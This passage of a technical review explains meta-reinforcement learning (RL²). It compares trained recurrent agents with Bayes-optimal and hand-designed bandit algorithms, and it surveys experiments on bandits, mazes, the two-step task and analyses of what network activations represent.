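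Among all the sampled trials, those that share a history therefore contain tasks in the proportions given by the correct belief. The network only needs to find the response that does best on average within each such group. Ortega and colleagues describe this as replacing a hard problem of probabilistic inference with curve fitting. In this approach, usually called amortised inference, the work is done during training, which often takes a great deal of computation, and the finished network then responds immediately.

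Learning to act is harder than learning to predict because the agent's choices determine its data. The value of an early action also depends on how well the agent uses the result, and at the start of training it uses results badly. The template that Ortega and colleagues propose therefore begins with random actions and slowly shifts towards those with the highest estimated value, so that the network has time to learn what each choice can lead to.

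### What the argument assumes

Ortega and colleagues themselves call it "a very strong assumption" that training finds the maximiser. The two-pull problem suggests why. The better policy leads by 0.008, while the reward from a single run of two pulls varies by about 0.7. To bring the random error in a comparison down to the size of that lead, one would need about 15,000 runs of each policy. A network that has already settled on B also produces hardly any trials that could show what A is good for. (How often training falls short in practice, and why, is a separate matter.)

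The network must also be able to represent the best policy, so its memory must distinguish any two histories that call for different behaviour, now or later. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang et al., 2020) notes that no one knows how to measure this effective capacity precisely, and it reports choosing the size of its networks by experiment. If the memory is too small, training can find at most the best policy possible with a memory of that size.

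Finally, new tasks must come from the same distribution as the training tasks. This distribution, p(M), is the agent's prior, its belief before any evidence. *VariBASed* (2026) separates the prior over the true task from the program that generates training environments, but in RL² that program supplies the prior, whatever the designers believe about the world. Suppose A never paid more than half the time in training, and the best policy was therefore to pull B every time. An agent that learned this policy would never discover that A pays 90 per cent of the time in a new task.

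A poor prior does more damage in reinforcement learning than in prediction, where corrective data arrive regardless of what the learner does. Lattimore (2015) makes this comparison in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, and also studies a family of near-Bayesian strategies whose prior is a bell curve, which rules nothing out. He proves that these strategies eventually recover from even a very bad prior, though their losses before then may be much larger. An RL² network has no such guarantee, because its objective gives no weight to histories that never occur in training. The theory therefore doesn't determine how the network responds to them.

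Even if all these conditions hold, the result is optimal only on average. Ortega and colleagues point out that the objective doesn't account for how much the reward varies. A policy that earns slightly more on average but occasionally fails badly therefore scores higher than a steadier one.

### Comparison with hand-designed algorithms

Statisticians and computer scientists have designed many algorithms for bandits, and three of them serve as the usual points of comparison.

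Thompson sampling draws one possible payoff probability for each arm from its current beliefs and pulls the arm with the highest draw. It explores because an uncertain arm sometimes gets a high draw. It does not account for the time left, so in the two-pull problem it would choose arm A, if it were untried, 45 per cent of the time, even on the last pull.

UCB (upper confidence bound) needs no prior. It pulls each arm once and then picks the arm with the largest value of

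μ̂ᵢ + c √(2 log t / Tᵢ),

where μ̂ᵢ is the arm's average payoff so far, Tᵢ the number of times the agent has pulled it, t the current step and c a constant. The second term is a bonus for arms the agent knows little about. With a suitable c, UCB's regret on any fixed bandit grows only with the logarithm of the number of pulls, and in the long run no algorithm that does reasonably well on every bandit can improve on that rate. A Bayes-optimal agent gives up this kind of guarantee for the best average over the tasks it expects. The two also behave differently near the end of a task. UCB's bonus for a neglected arm keeps growing, whereas a Bayes-optimal agent has no reason to explore on its last pull.

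The Gittins index comes closest to the ideal. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, explain it as a comparison between an uncertain option and an equivalent certain one. An arm's index is the sure payment per pull at which the agent would be indifferent between taking the payment and trying the arm, with the freedom to give the arm up later. It is equal to

G = max_τ E[ Σ_{t<τ} γᵗ rₜ ] / E[ Σ_{t<τ} γᵗ ],

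where τ is a rule for when to stop pulling the arm, after at least one pull. For A with two pulls left and no discounting, the best rule is to continue only after a win. This gives an expected reward of 5/6 in an expected 1.5 pulls, so the index is 5/9, the limit found above.

| Policy | Expected reward in the two-pull problem |
|---|---|
| Knows A's probability in advance | 1.30 |
| Bayes-optimal, or Gittins index for two pulls | 1.108 |
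| Plans with a fixed belief (B twice) | 1.10 |
| Thompson sampling | 1.07 |
| UCB (each arm once) | 1.05 |

Thompson sampling and UCB do well over long runs, so two pulls are a harsh test for them. The table still shows how much the ideal policy depends on knowing the horizon.

Gittins proved that an agent with several unknown arms can compute each arm's index separately and pull the arm with the highest one, without planning for all the arms together. This is exactly optimal if the arms are independent, the number of steps is unlimited and each step's reward counts for a fixed fraction as much as the previous step's. Under these conditions, an arm keeps its index while the agent pulls others, so the agent can return to it later with the same prospects.

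With a fixed number of pulls this is no longer true, because each pull reduces the time left for every arm, including the idle ones. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) therefore classes such bandits as "restless". Lattimore gives an example with two pulls and two unknown arms with normally distributed payoffs. The first arm has an expected payoff of 0, and its true mean is more uncertain than the second arm's. The index rule picks the second arm once that arm's expected payoff exceeds about 0.082, but the optimal policy does so only above about 0.116. The loss from using the index rule is usually tiny, and for two arms and short horizons Lattimore found the rule almost indistinguishable from the optimal policy.

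Duan and colleagues compared RL² with the Gittins index on bandit tasks with a fixed number of pulls, and they had to approximate the index. A network that scored slightly higher than the index would therefore not contradict the theory.

The training signal determines which of these algorithms a network should learn to imitate. Ortega and colleagues show that a network trained to predict informed experts' actions, rather than to maximise reward, should ideally learn Thompson sampling. After one win on the left in the mirrored bandits, 73 per cent of the experts would pull left, so the network would learn to pull left 73 per cent of the time. Training on reward does not favour dividing choices in that proportion.

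### Optimal behaviour does not determine the computation

The best policy in the two-pull problem is to pull A, then pull A again if it won and B if it lost. A program containing only this rule is Bayes-optimal, though it stores no probabilities or counts. It also learns, by Tom Mitchell's definition, because its expected reward rises from 0.5 on the first pull to 0.61 on the second. A program that updates a complete belief state and solves the value equation would choose the same actions and collect the same reward, so training on reward can't favour one program over the other.

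A list of responses soon becomes impractical in longer tasks, so a network would plausibly merge equivalent histories, as counts do. The optimality argument does not require this. According to Ortega and colleagues, the objective does not force the network to find the smallest sufficient summary, and training runs with different random starting weights can produce different internal machines. Mikulik and colleagues therefore treat it as a separate, stronger claim that trained agents carry out Bayesian updates in their memory.

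*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) notes that a recurrent network's hidden state can in principle encode the belief state, because the history contains everything needed to compute it. Researchers have to examine a trained network's activations to find out whether it does this.

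## What do trained agents do on new tasks with frozen weights?

In both 2016 papers, the researchers freeze a trained network's weights, give it new tasks, and compare its rewards with those of algorithms that people designed for such tasks. The tasks range from bandits, where the agent only needs to find out which arm gives the most reward, to mazes that it sees through a simulated camera.

### Bandits against hand-designed algorithms

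Duan and colleagues trained networks on bandits with 5, 10 or 50 arms and 10, 100 or 500 pulls, drawing each arm's reward probability uniformly between 0 and 1. For each of the nine combinations, they averaged the total reward over 1,000 test bandits. The hand-designed algorithms had some help, since the researchers gave Thompson sampling and the Gittins index the true distribution of reward probabilities and tuned every algorithm's settings separately for each combination.

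These are the average totals for ten arms. The last row follows from the distribution, because the best of ten such arms gives a reward 10/11 of the time on average.

| | 10 pulls | 100 pulls | 500 pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5.0 | 49.9 | 249.0 |
| Thompson sampling | 5.5 | 76.7 | 429.5 |
| UCB | 6.7 | 82.4 | 437.1 |
| Gittins index (approximate) | 6.6 | 82.8 | 437.8 |
| RL² | 6.7 | 83.5 | 432.5 |
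| Knows the best arm in advance | 9.1 | 90.9 | 454.5 |

With 100 pulls, RL² earned about four fifths of the extra reward that perfect knowledge of the arms would give over random choice. Its average reward over 1,000 such bandits was only 0.7 higher than that of the Gittins index, and chance alone should move such an average by about 0.3.

Thompson sampling does worst of the designed algorithms in the table when few pulls are available, because it ignores how many are left. With 50 arms and 100 pulls, it collected a reward of 64.5, against 84.9 for RL² and 85.2 for the Gittins index. Among dozens of untried arms, one nearly always gets a high random draw, so Thompson sampling keeps trying new ones. A network trained on tasks of exactly 100 pulls can learn when to stop searching. Duan and colleagues similarly note that most published algorithms aim for low regret in the very long run, which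 leaves some room to beat them on short tasks.

The ranking changes at 500 pulls. With ten arms, RL² scored below both UCB and the Gittins index. The highest score, 438.9, came from an optimistic variant of Thompson sampling that uses the most favourable of several draws. With 50 arms, RL² fell further behind the Gittins index.

Wang and colleagues measured regret on two-armed bandits with independent arms. Their networks had lower regret than Thompson sampling and UCB, but higher than the Gittins index. These results are for well-tuned networks. The researchers tried 100 combinations of learning rate and discount factor, picked the best five on half of the test bandits, and reported the average of those five on the other half so that lucky scores in the first half wouldn't inflate the result.

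Both papers find that a general-purpose outer algorithm can train an agent to solve bandit problems about as well as specialised bandit algorithms do, at least on short tasks.

### What happens without the reward input

Wang and colleagues' network fell to chance without the reward input, although it still received its last action and the number of steps so far. On the independent bandits, choosing at random gives a regret of about 17 over 100 pulls, because the better of the two arms gives a reward two thirds of the time on average, while a random choice gives one half of the time.

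The same thing happened on a much easier bandit, where one arm gave a reward 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, and on the two-step task described below. The control rules out several simple explanations for good scores. Without using the reward input, the network could have learned to prefer one position or to follow a timetable such as "try both arms for ten steps and then settle". Neither strategy would find the better arm more often than chance, because its position changes from task to task.

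The control doesn't distinguish a sophisticated learner from a crude one, because an agent that repeats a choice after a win and switches after a loss would also perform at chance without the reward.

### Do agents use what their training tasks had in common?

In a second set of bandits, the two reward probabilities always added up to 1, so if the left arm gave a reward 70 per cent of the time, the right arm gave one 30 per cent of the time. A loss on the left is then as informative as a win on the right. The usual forms of UCB and Thompson sampling treat each arm separately, so they don't use this connection.

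Wang and colleagues used four versions of the correlated bandit. In the uniform version, the left arm's reward probability could take any value between 0 and 1. In the others, the two arms' reward probabilities were 10 and 90 per cent (easy), 25 and 75 per cent (medium), or 40 and 60 per cent (hard), with the better arm chosen at random. The researchers trained agents on each of these four distributions and on the independent bandits, then tested them on all five, which gave 25 pairings of training and test distributions.

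| Trained on | Results on correlated bandits | Results on independent bandits |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | worse than agents trained on correlated arms | better than agents trained on correlated arms |
| Correlated, uniform | close to the Gittins index | impaired |
| Correlated, easy or medium | good on the uniform version too; on the hard version, as good as agents trained on it, or slightly better | impaired |
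| Correlated, hard | good on the hard version, relatively poor on the other three | impaired |

Training on correlated arms thus helps on tasks with the same correlation but hurts on tasks without it. To see how it could hurt, suppose the left arm gives a reward 60 per cent of the time and the right arm, independently, 90 per cent. An agent that relies on the two probabilities adding up to 1 would take its wins on the left as evidence that the right arm gives a reward only 40 per cent of the time, so it would have no reason to try the right arm.

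The good transfer among the correlated bandits is less impressive than it looks, because the same policy is optimal for the easy, medium, hard and uniform versions. In all four, each pull gives equally good evidence about both arms, so the agent never needs to explore. The best policy is to count each win on the left or loss on the right as a point for the left arm, count each win on the right or loss on the left as a point for the right arm, and pull the arm with more points. An agent that learned this rule on easy bandits could use it unchanged on hard ones.

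By the same reasoning, agents trained on the hard version should have done well on the other three, but they did not. The hard bandits give a weak signal, so training may never have quite reached the best policy. Wang and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of the original problem may be to blame. The network may also have had too little practice with long winning streaks, which occur when an arm gives a reward 90 per cent of the time but are rare when the better arm does so only 60 per cent of the time.

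### Paying for information

An agent facing correlated arms can learn all it needs while always pulling the arm that looks best. In the bandit with the informative eleventh arm, the trained agent instead pulled that arm first, giving up 0.85 in expected reward.

Thompson sampling can't find this strategy, even with the correct prior. It samples one possible task at a time and pulls the best arm for that task, which is never the eleventh. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, it searched the other arms and, if it found the best one, kept pulling it. UCB did even worse because it tried every arm once, even after finding the best one.

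Two features of the design made the task easier for the agent. The informative arm was always in the same position, so the network could learn to always pull it first. The network also received the reward as a set of separate signals, one for each possible amount, so it only had to link each signal to one arm rather than interpret a number. Even so, the agent could not rely on a fixed sequence of moves, because the second pull had to depend on the result of the first.

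Agents may not look for information unless someone builds a source of it into the task. Tuzsus, Brands and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners*, trained networks of 24 designs on four-armed bandits whose rewards drifted over time, then compared the frozen networks with 31 people who had played the same bandits for 300 rounds. The best design, an LSTM with random noise in its computations, scored as well as the people. However, people tended to choose options they were uncertain about, beyond what the options' expected rewards would explain, and the networks did not. The networks also had a stronger tendency than people to repeat their earlier choices regardless of reward.

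The two findings are compatible. Pulling the eleventh arm reveals the answer immediately and with certainty, whereas checking a neglected arm once in a drifting bandit usually gains little. Training may strengthen only the kinds of exploration that raise total reward enough, so an agent can match human scores without exploring as humans do.

*Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* later applied the same idea to "mental" actions, such as recalling a memory or simulating a future action. Its recurrent network, trained by meta-reinforcement learning, can choose these as well as physical actions. A mental action does not change the environment, but it slightly reduces the reward and returns information as part of the next input. The network has to learn when more information is worth the lost reward, the same trade-off as with the eleventh arm.

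### Adjusting the speed of learning

If an arm's reward probability can change during the task, old results gradually lose their value. How quickly an agent should discount them depends on how fast things are changing. The Rescorla–Wagner rule, a standard model of learning in psychology, expresses this with a single number, the learning rate α:

V ← V + α(r − V),

where V is the estimated value of an action and r the latest reward. Suppose an agent estimates that the left arm pays 0.8, and the next pull gives 0. With α = 0.1 the estimate drops to 0.72, and the agent stays. With α = 0.5 it drops to 0.4. If the two arms' probabilities add up to 1, the right arm now looks better, and the agent should switch. A low rate suits a stable bandit, where one loss is probably bad luck, and a high rate suits one that changes often.

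Wang and colleagues trained an agent on two-armed bandits of this kind. The probabilities changed slowly in some tasks and quickly in others, and the agent could tell which only from the rewards. The trained agent had lower regret than UCB, Thompson sampling and a Rescorla–Wagner learner whose learning rate was fixed at 0.5, the best single value for the mixture of tasks. This version of Thompson sampling allowed for drifting probabilities but assumed the same speed of change in every task.

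To test whether the agent adjusted its learning rate, the researchers fitted the Rescorla–Wagner rule to its choices. They grouped the tasks into blocks of ten that were all slow or all fast, and estimated the learning rate, α, separately for each block. The estimated rate was higher in the fast blocks, and a model with a separate rate for each block described the choices better than one with a fixed rate, even after a penalty for the extra parameters. When they ran the same analysis on a learner with a fixed rate, separate rates gave no benefit and the estimate matched the true value, so the method does not create the effect by itself.

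The fitted rule describes the agent's behaviour imperfectly. The fit improved when the researchers allowed for some choices that did not depend on estimated values. They concluded that the network's algorithm is not exactly Rescorla–Wagner.

Estimates from whole blocks can't show how quickly the agent adapts. In a 2018 follow-up, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick used 200-step tasks in which a stable period of 100 steps came before or after a period with a reversal every 25 steps. They fitted the learning rate to windows of ten consecutive steps. With the weights frozen, the rate rose and fell within a single task as conditions changed. They note that these inner rates were orders of magnitude larger than the outer algorithm's rate of 0.00005. The comparison is loose because the outer rate scales changes to weights and the inner rate changes to an estimate of reward.

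### Random decision processes

Bandits have no states to move between, so Duan and colleagues also generated random MDPs with 10 states and 5 actions. Each action in each state had its own random average reward and its own probabilities of leading to each state. Every episode started in the same state and lasted 10 steps, and the agent had 10 to 100 episodes to learn each MDP.

The strongest baselines in this test are two algorithms that plan using what they have learned about the MDP. One, BEB, adds a bonus to actions it has rarely tried. The other, optimistic posterior sampling, extends Thompson sampling to MDPs. It samples MDPs that fit the evidence and follows an optimistic plan for a whole episode.

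| Episodes per task | Random choice | BEB | Optimistic posterior sampling | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100.1 | 150.2 | 144.1 | 156.2 |
| 25 | 250.2 | 427.8 | 425.2 | 445.7 |
| 50 | 499.7 | 917.8 | 930.7 | 936.1 |
| 75 | 749.9 | 1422.6 | 1449.2 | 1428.8 |
| 100 | 999.4 | 1935.1 | 1973.9 | 1913.7 |

With 10 episodes, the agent has 100 steps to learn about 50 state-action pairs, or two steps per pair, which is too few to estimate the whole MDP. Duan and colleagues think RL² performs best here because training on such short tasks teaches it to stop exploring sooner and use what it has found.

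By 75 episodes, optimistic posterior sampling is ahead, and by 100 it earns 1.97 per step against 1.91 for RL². Duan and colleagues attribute the reversal to the outer problem getting harder as tasks get longer. The discount factor of 0.99 may also have contributed, since it gives almost no weight to rewards near the end of a 1,000-step task, while all rewards in the table are weighted equally.

### Mazes

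In Duan and colleagues' largest experiment, the agent had to find a target in a maze that it saw only as a stream of small colour images. The maze and the target's position stayed the same for two episodes. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the target, a penalty of 0.04 for each step, and a small additional penalty for bumping into a wall. It was trained on 1,000 mazes of 5 by 5 cells and tested on 1,000 others.

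In the best training run, the average successful path shrank from 52.4 steps in the first episode to 39.1 in the second, a saving worth about half the reward for reaching the target. The second path was no longer than the first in 91.7 per cent of the mazes. An agent that carried nothing over from the first episode would achieve this only about half the time, or somewhat more because ties count.

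In the second episode, the agent usually remembered where the target was and went straight to it, but occasionally it seemed to have forgotten and searched again. It had found the target in over 99 per cent of first episodes, so these failures come from not remembering the location or not using that memory.

The researchers also ran the same agent for five episodes, though it had trained on only two. Paths in episodes three to five averaged between 42.6 and 43.9 steps, so the agent kept most of its gain but did not improve further.

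In mazes of 9 by 9 cells, larger than any in training, the agent still found the target in 97 per cent of first episodes. The average successful path fell from 180.1 steps in the first episode to 151.8 in the second, and the second path was no longer than the first in 71.4 per cent of cases. But in episodes three to five the average rose again to between 162 and 169 steps, not far from the first-episode average given margins of error of about 6 steps either way. The agent's ability to navigate carried over to the larger mazes better than its ability to use what it had found in earlier episodes.

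The navigation study by Mirowski and colleagues shows a steeper drop, from about 100 steps to about 30, but its agent had less to remember. The maze is I-shaped and never changes. Only the goal moves, between four alcoves, so the weights can store the layout and the hidden state only has to store which alcove contains the goal. After the first visit, the network's estimate of future reward rose well before the goal came into view, as expected if the agent remembered the location.

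### Unfamiliar pictures in familiar roles

Wang and colleagues also adapted Harlow's monkey experiment for a network. The agent faced a simulated screen of 84 by 84 pixels. After it turned its gaze to a cross in the centre, two photographs appeared, one on the left and one on the right. Looking at one gave a reward of 1, and looking at the other gave a reward of −1. The same two photographs appeared for up to ten rounds, switching sides at random, before a new pair replaced them.

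The researchers froze the weights and tested the agents on 1,000 photographs that had never appeared in training. Successful agents had to choose at random in the first round, but from the second round on they picked the rewarded photograph every time, whether or not their first guess had been right.

The photographs were new, so the weights can't have stored which one was rewarded. They did hold everything else, including how to control the gaze, how to tell photographs apart, and the rule that the same photograph stays good throughout. The agent only had to learn which of the two was rewarded, so learning it in one round is less remarkable than it may sound. The hard part is remembering which unfamiliar photograph was rewarded while the agent searches for the cross and the photographs change sides.

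A network might have solved the task with a shortcut, such as remembering only the unrewarded picture and avoiding it. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick therefore trained the same kind of network on a version in which the unrewarded picture was new in every round. An agent that guesses wrong in the first round never sees that picture again, so it has to infer that the other picture is the rewarded one and recognise it later. As before, the network performed at chance in the first round and chose almost perfectly afterwards.

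### The two-step task and the question of planning

Neuroscientists use the two-step task to distinguish model-free learning, which strengthens whatever action came before a reward, from model-based learning, which uses knowledge of where actions lead to find the one most likely to reach the rewarding state. In the original design, as *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* describes it, a first choice leads to one of two second-stage states. Each option leads to its usual state 70 per cent of the time (a common transition) and to the other 30 per cent of the time (a rare one).

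In Wang and colleagues' version, left leads to one state, say red, 75 per cent of the time and to the other, blue, 25 per cent of the time. Right does the reverse. One state gives a reward 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, and which state is better changes from task to task.

An agent's choice after a rare transition can distinguish model-free from model-based learning. Suppose the agent goes left, reaches the blue state through a rare transition, and receives a reward. A model-free learner becomes more likely to go left again, while a model-based learner switches to the right because going right usually leads to blue.

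| Last round | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | repeats its choice | repeats its choice |
| Common transition, no reward | switches | switches |
| Rare transition, reward | repeats its choice | switches |
| Rare transition, no reward | switches | repeats its choice |

The entries are tendencies rather than certainties. The trained agent showed the model-based pattern, although the outer algorithm that had trained it was model-free.

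Wang and colleagues warned that a model-free system can produce the same pattern if it represents the situation in a suitable way, and they suspected that their network did this. They took the point from *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015), which reported simulations of several such systems.

The simplest one treats the last outcome as a cue. It goes left after a reward in red or a failure in blue, and right after a reward in blue or a failure in red. These four responses are a fixed habit, but they match the model-based column of the table exactly. The system does not look ahead or need to represent that left leads to red.

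In Wang and colleagues' version of the task, this habit also earns close to the maximum average reward. An agent that knew the better state would earn 0.70 per round, and one that chose at random would earn 0.50. One outcome identifies the better state correctly 90 per cent of the time, so an agent that follows only the last outcome earns 0.66. Training therefore offers little extra reward for a more elaborate strategy.

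Akam and colleagues also simulated a second system, which estimates the probability that red is the better state and updates it by Bayes' rule after every round. It has a fixed response for each conclusion. It also never plans ahead, and in the simulations it earned as much as the model-based learner.

The simpler habit depends only on the last outcome, so checking whether earlier outcomes also affect an agent's choices can expose it. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick ran this test in 2018 on a version of the task in which the better state occasionally changed, and found that outcomes from several rounds earlier still influenced their agent. They took this to rule out an alternative, model-free mechanism. The result is evidence against a habit based on the last outcome alone, but earlier outcomes also influence the system with the running estimate. In Akam and colleagues' simulations, that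 system and the model-based learner looked very similar round by round, and only a detailed statistical fit could tell them apart.

Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, examined the question with a more sensitive analysis. They trained an agent by meta-reinforcement learning on a two-step task and plotted, for each round, how strongly it preferred one action over the other and how much the latest outcome changed that preference. Different learning rules produce different shapes in this plot. An agent that learns values in the usual way changes its preference most after a surprise, because its prediction was far off. A Bayesian agent that is already nearly certain hardly changes its preference after one surprising result.

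The trained agent resembled a Bayesian agent that tracks only the probability that a particular state is the better one, not a model-based planner. The match was not perfect, because the same outcome could change the same preference by slightly different amounts, depending on what had happened earlier. Wang and colleagues seem to have been right in their 2016 suspicion, at least for this task. Their agent's choices are good evidence that it learned which state was better, but poor evidence that it planned.

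### Telling learning from habit and recall

An agent can score well on a new task without learning anything there, either because a fixed habit happens to suit the task or because the agent recalls a similar task from training. Improvement within the task is better evidence of learning. An agent whose habit ignores its experience does as well on the first attempt as on the last, on average, and an agent that could recall the answer from training would not have to guess in the first round with new photographs.

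An agent's paths through a maze could get shorter just because it has seen more of the walls, so improvement alone doesn't show that the agent uses reward. If performance falls to chance without the reward input, the agent must have been using the rewards to choose its actions.

An agent that habitually treats the last outcome as a cue has both properties, since it starts at chance, does better from the second round on, and fails without the reward. It does learn by the definition used for the bandit player, though it remembers only one outcome at a time. Testing whether an agent does more than this requires a task where remembering one outcome is not enough.

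Giving up reward for information is one such sign, since an agent that only repeats what was rewarded before would never choose an arm with a lower reward. The evidence from the eleven-armed bandit would be stronger if the informative arm had changed position between tasks, so that the agent had to find it. Because the arm stayed in the same place, the agent had to use the information within the task but could have learned to choose that arm during training.

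An adjustable learning rate is harder to imitate. A rule that always follows the last outcome behaves as if its learning rate were 1, in stable and unstable tasks alike. To learn more slowly when the bandit is stable, the agent has to detect a pattern across many rewards and use it to adjust how much the next one affects its behavior. If training contained only two speeds of change, slow and fast, the agent might still recognize which one it is facing and use a learning rate that suits it. Testing the frozen network at speeds between and beyond those two would help show whether it is recognizing familiar tasks or adjusting its learning rate more generally.

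## What do the network's activations compute?

A network can act like an ideal Bayesian agent without storing any probabilities, as a short rule did in the two-pull problem. Larger tasks leave even more room for different solutions. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) covers a standard task in which a network adds up one of two noisy signals, depending on a cue. Trained networks usually store the running total as a position along a line of stable activity patterns, but the researchers also found networks that solve the task without such a line. *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that, on a similar task, networks trained on reward often settled into persistent oscillations when the evidence was ambiguous, while networks trained on correct answers used a different strategy.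 Neither study involved meta-learning, but both used the same general kind of network as RL².

Alver and Precup (2021), in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, suspected that the hidden state of an RL² agent acts as a belief about which task it faces. To test this, they replaced the memory carried between episodes with the information they thought it held. Their comparison agent, RL¹, resets its memory after every episode, and from the second episode on, its input identifies the current task.

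The two agents behaved alike. In a bandit where one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other never does, both guessed on the first of ten pulls and then chose the rewarding arm, earning an average total reward of 9.5. In a corridor with a goal at one end, both searched in the first episode and went straight to the goal in the second.

The result suggests that the only information an agent needs to carry from one episode to the next is which task it is in. It is weak evidence about how the network represents this information, because in both environments a single episode reveals the task with certainty. A belief state, a record of the winning arm, and a rule of repeating whatever was rewarded would therefore all produce the same scores.

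### Why finding a belief in the activations proves little

Researchers can also look for the belief directly. They record the hidden state at each step, compute the correct belief from the same history, and train a second model, a decoder, to predict the belief from the hidden state. If the decoder succeeds, the hidden state contains enough information to compute the belief, but the decoder may be doing that computation rather than the network.

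A single untrained unit shows how. Suppose it halves its previous value at each step and adds 1 if a coin lands heads:

h(t) = ½ h(t−1) + x(t),  h(0) = 0,

where x(t) is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. An ideal predictor that considers every bias of the coin equally likely needs only the number of heads and tails.

| Heads in three tosses | Possible values of the unit | Ideal probability of heads on the next toss |
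|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.75, 1.25, 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.8 |

Each of the eight possible toss sequences gives the unit a different value, so a flexible decoder can learn to convert every value into the right probability. The decoder does the counting, since the unit only records the tosses in order.

Large recurrent networks with random weights tend to do the same with more complicated inputs. Mikulik and colleagues call this a reservoir effect. On bandit tasks, they could often recover the ideal agent's state about as accurately from an untrained network as from a trained one.

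### Comparing two agents as state machines

Mikulik and colleagues therefore used a stricter test, which they adapted from theoretical computer science. A network with frozen weights and a fixed starting state is a state machine. It consists of two functions,

s(t) = g(x(t), s(t−1)),  y(t) = f(x(t), s(t−1)),

where x is the input, s the state and y the output. The ideal agent has the same form. On a bandit with wins and losses, its state is the count of each for each arm, g adds one to a count, and f chooses the next arm.

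One machine simulates another if there is a map from the second machine's states to the first's such that the same inputs always lead to corresponding states, and corresponding states give the same outputs. If each machine simulates the other, they are computationally equivalent.

Networks have continuous states and can receive too many input sequences to check them all, so the researchers test for approximate simulation:

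1. They give both agents the same inputs. On bandits, the trained network chooses the arms, and the ideal agent receives the same actions and rewards.
2. They record both agents' states. The network's state has 64 or 512 numbers and the ideal agent's has two to four, so they reduce the network's state to the same number of dimensions, keeping the directions in which it varies most.
3. They train a small separate network to map one agent's states to the other's, using 500 runs, and test it on 500 new ones.
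4. They measure the state mismatch, the average squared distance between each mapped state and the state that the other agent actually reached.
5. They measure the output mismatch. For this they put the mapped state into the other agent and compare the resulting predictions, or the expected rewards on bandits, with those of the original agent.
6. They repeat the procedure in the opposite direction.

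An untrained network may pass the state comparison in one direction because of the reservoir effect, but its outputs differ from the ideal ones because it has not learned to use its record of past inputs.

### A good match in only one direction

The test requires a known ideal solution, so Mikulik and colleagues chose 14 tasks of 20 steps for which they could compute one. In ten, the network only predicts the next observation, such as a coin toss or a draw from a normal distribution with an unknown mean. The other four are two-armed bandits, two with wins and losses and two with normally distributed rewards. For these, the ideal player is one that follows the Gittins index, which is nearly optimal here.

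The researchers trained ten networks on each task. The networks' predictions were almost indistinguishable from those of the ideal agents, and on bandits the networks collected essentially the same reward. Early in training, networks with different starting weights behaved differently, but they all converged on the ideal behaviour.

In the internal comparison, the ideal agent simulated the trained networks well, with small mismatches in both states and outputs, but the networks often failed to simulate the ideal agent.

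For example, the ideal agent is in the same state, "two heads, one tail", after the coin tosses heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, but the network may be in a different state after each. If so, a function can map both of the network's states to the ideal agent's one state, but not the reverse, because a function can't map one state to two.

The halving unit represents the ideal state "two heads, one tail" as 0.75, 1.25 or 1.5, depending on the order of the tosses. If the three sequences are equally common, the map with the smallest squared error gives their average, about 1.17, which no sequence of three tosses produces. A network placed in a state it never normally reaches may respond badly. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that their networks keep such unnecessary distinctions, because training does not directly penalise them.

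The successful direction is also weaker evidence than it looks. A network that recorded all its inputs and had learned to respond optimally could also pass the test in this direction. The map would turn the record into counts, and the outputs would match because both agents behave optimally. Reducing the network's state to a few dimensions makes this harder, but untrained networks still often passed the state comparison on bandits.

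The results are therefore consistent with a network whose memory contains the statistics it needs, mixed with details about the order of events. They do not show that the network stores those statistics separately, so in this respect the paper's title, *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, overstates its findings.

### Training the memory to predict

Reward may be a poor signal for organising a memory. In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo and colleagues compared RL² with an agent whose memory learns to predict what will happen next. Both agents have a recurrent layer of 256 units followed by a bottleneck of 4 to 16 units, through which all information must pass to reach the policy.

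Reinforcement learning trains the whole network in the RL² agent, but only the layers after the bottleneck in the predictive agent. The predictive agent's memory is trained on the errors of extra networks that use the bottleneck to predict the next observation and reward. A penalty keeps the bottleneck's estimate close to the previous one unless moving it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

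Kuo and colleagues used six classes of task:

- a two-armed bandit with fixed reward probabilities;
- dynamic bandits, whose arms switch between two reward probabilities;
- the Tiger task, in which the agent must find out which of two doors hides a tiger;
- a dynamic Tiger task, in which the tiger can change doors;
- an oracle bandit, in which one arm's reward identifies the best of ten other arms;
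- a cart on a track, which must find a hidden goal from noisy information about its distance.

Both agents came close to the best possible reward on most of these tasks, but RL² fell short on the oracle bandit and on the hardest version of the dynamic Tiger task.

The table gives the state mismatch between each agent's bottleneck and the ideal belief state, in hundredths. A lower number means a closer match.

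| Task | Network to ideal: RL² | Network to ideal: predictive | Ideal to network: RL² | Ideal to network: predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | 5.41 | 1.77 | 5.38 | 0.81 |
| Dynamic bandit, arms with different reward probabilities | 0.34 | 0.93 | 3.49 | 1.45 |
| Dynamic Tiger, easier version | 0.04 | 0.10 | 6.27 | 1.78 |
| Oracle bandit | 6.45 | 0.08 | 51.29 | 2.33 |
| Cart with hidden goal | 2.35 | 0.24 | 30.51 | 13.16 |

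In the second and third rows, the ideal belief is slightly easier to recover from RL² than from the predictive agent, so a decoding study of those tasks alone would have favoured RL². The predictive agent has the lower mismatch in all five rows only in the opposite direction, when the agent's activations are predicted from the ideal belief and unnecessary distinctions in them cause errors.

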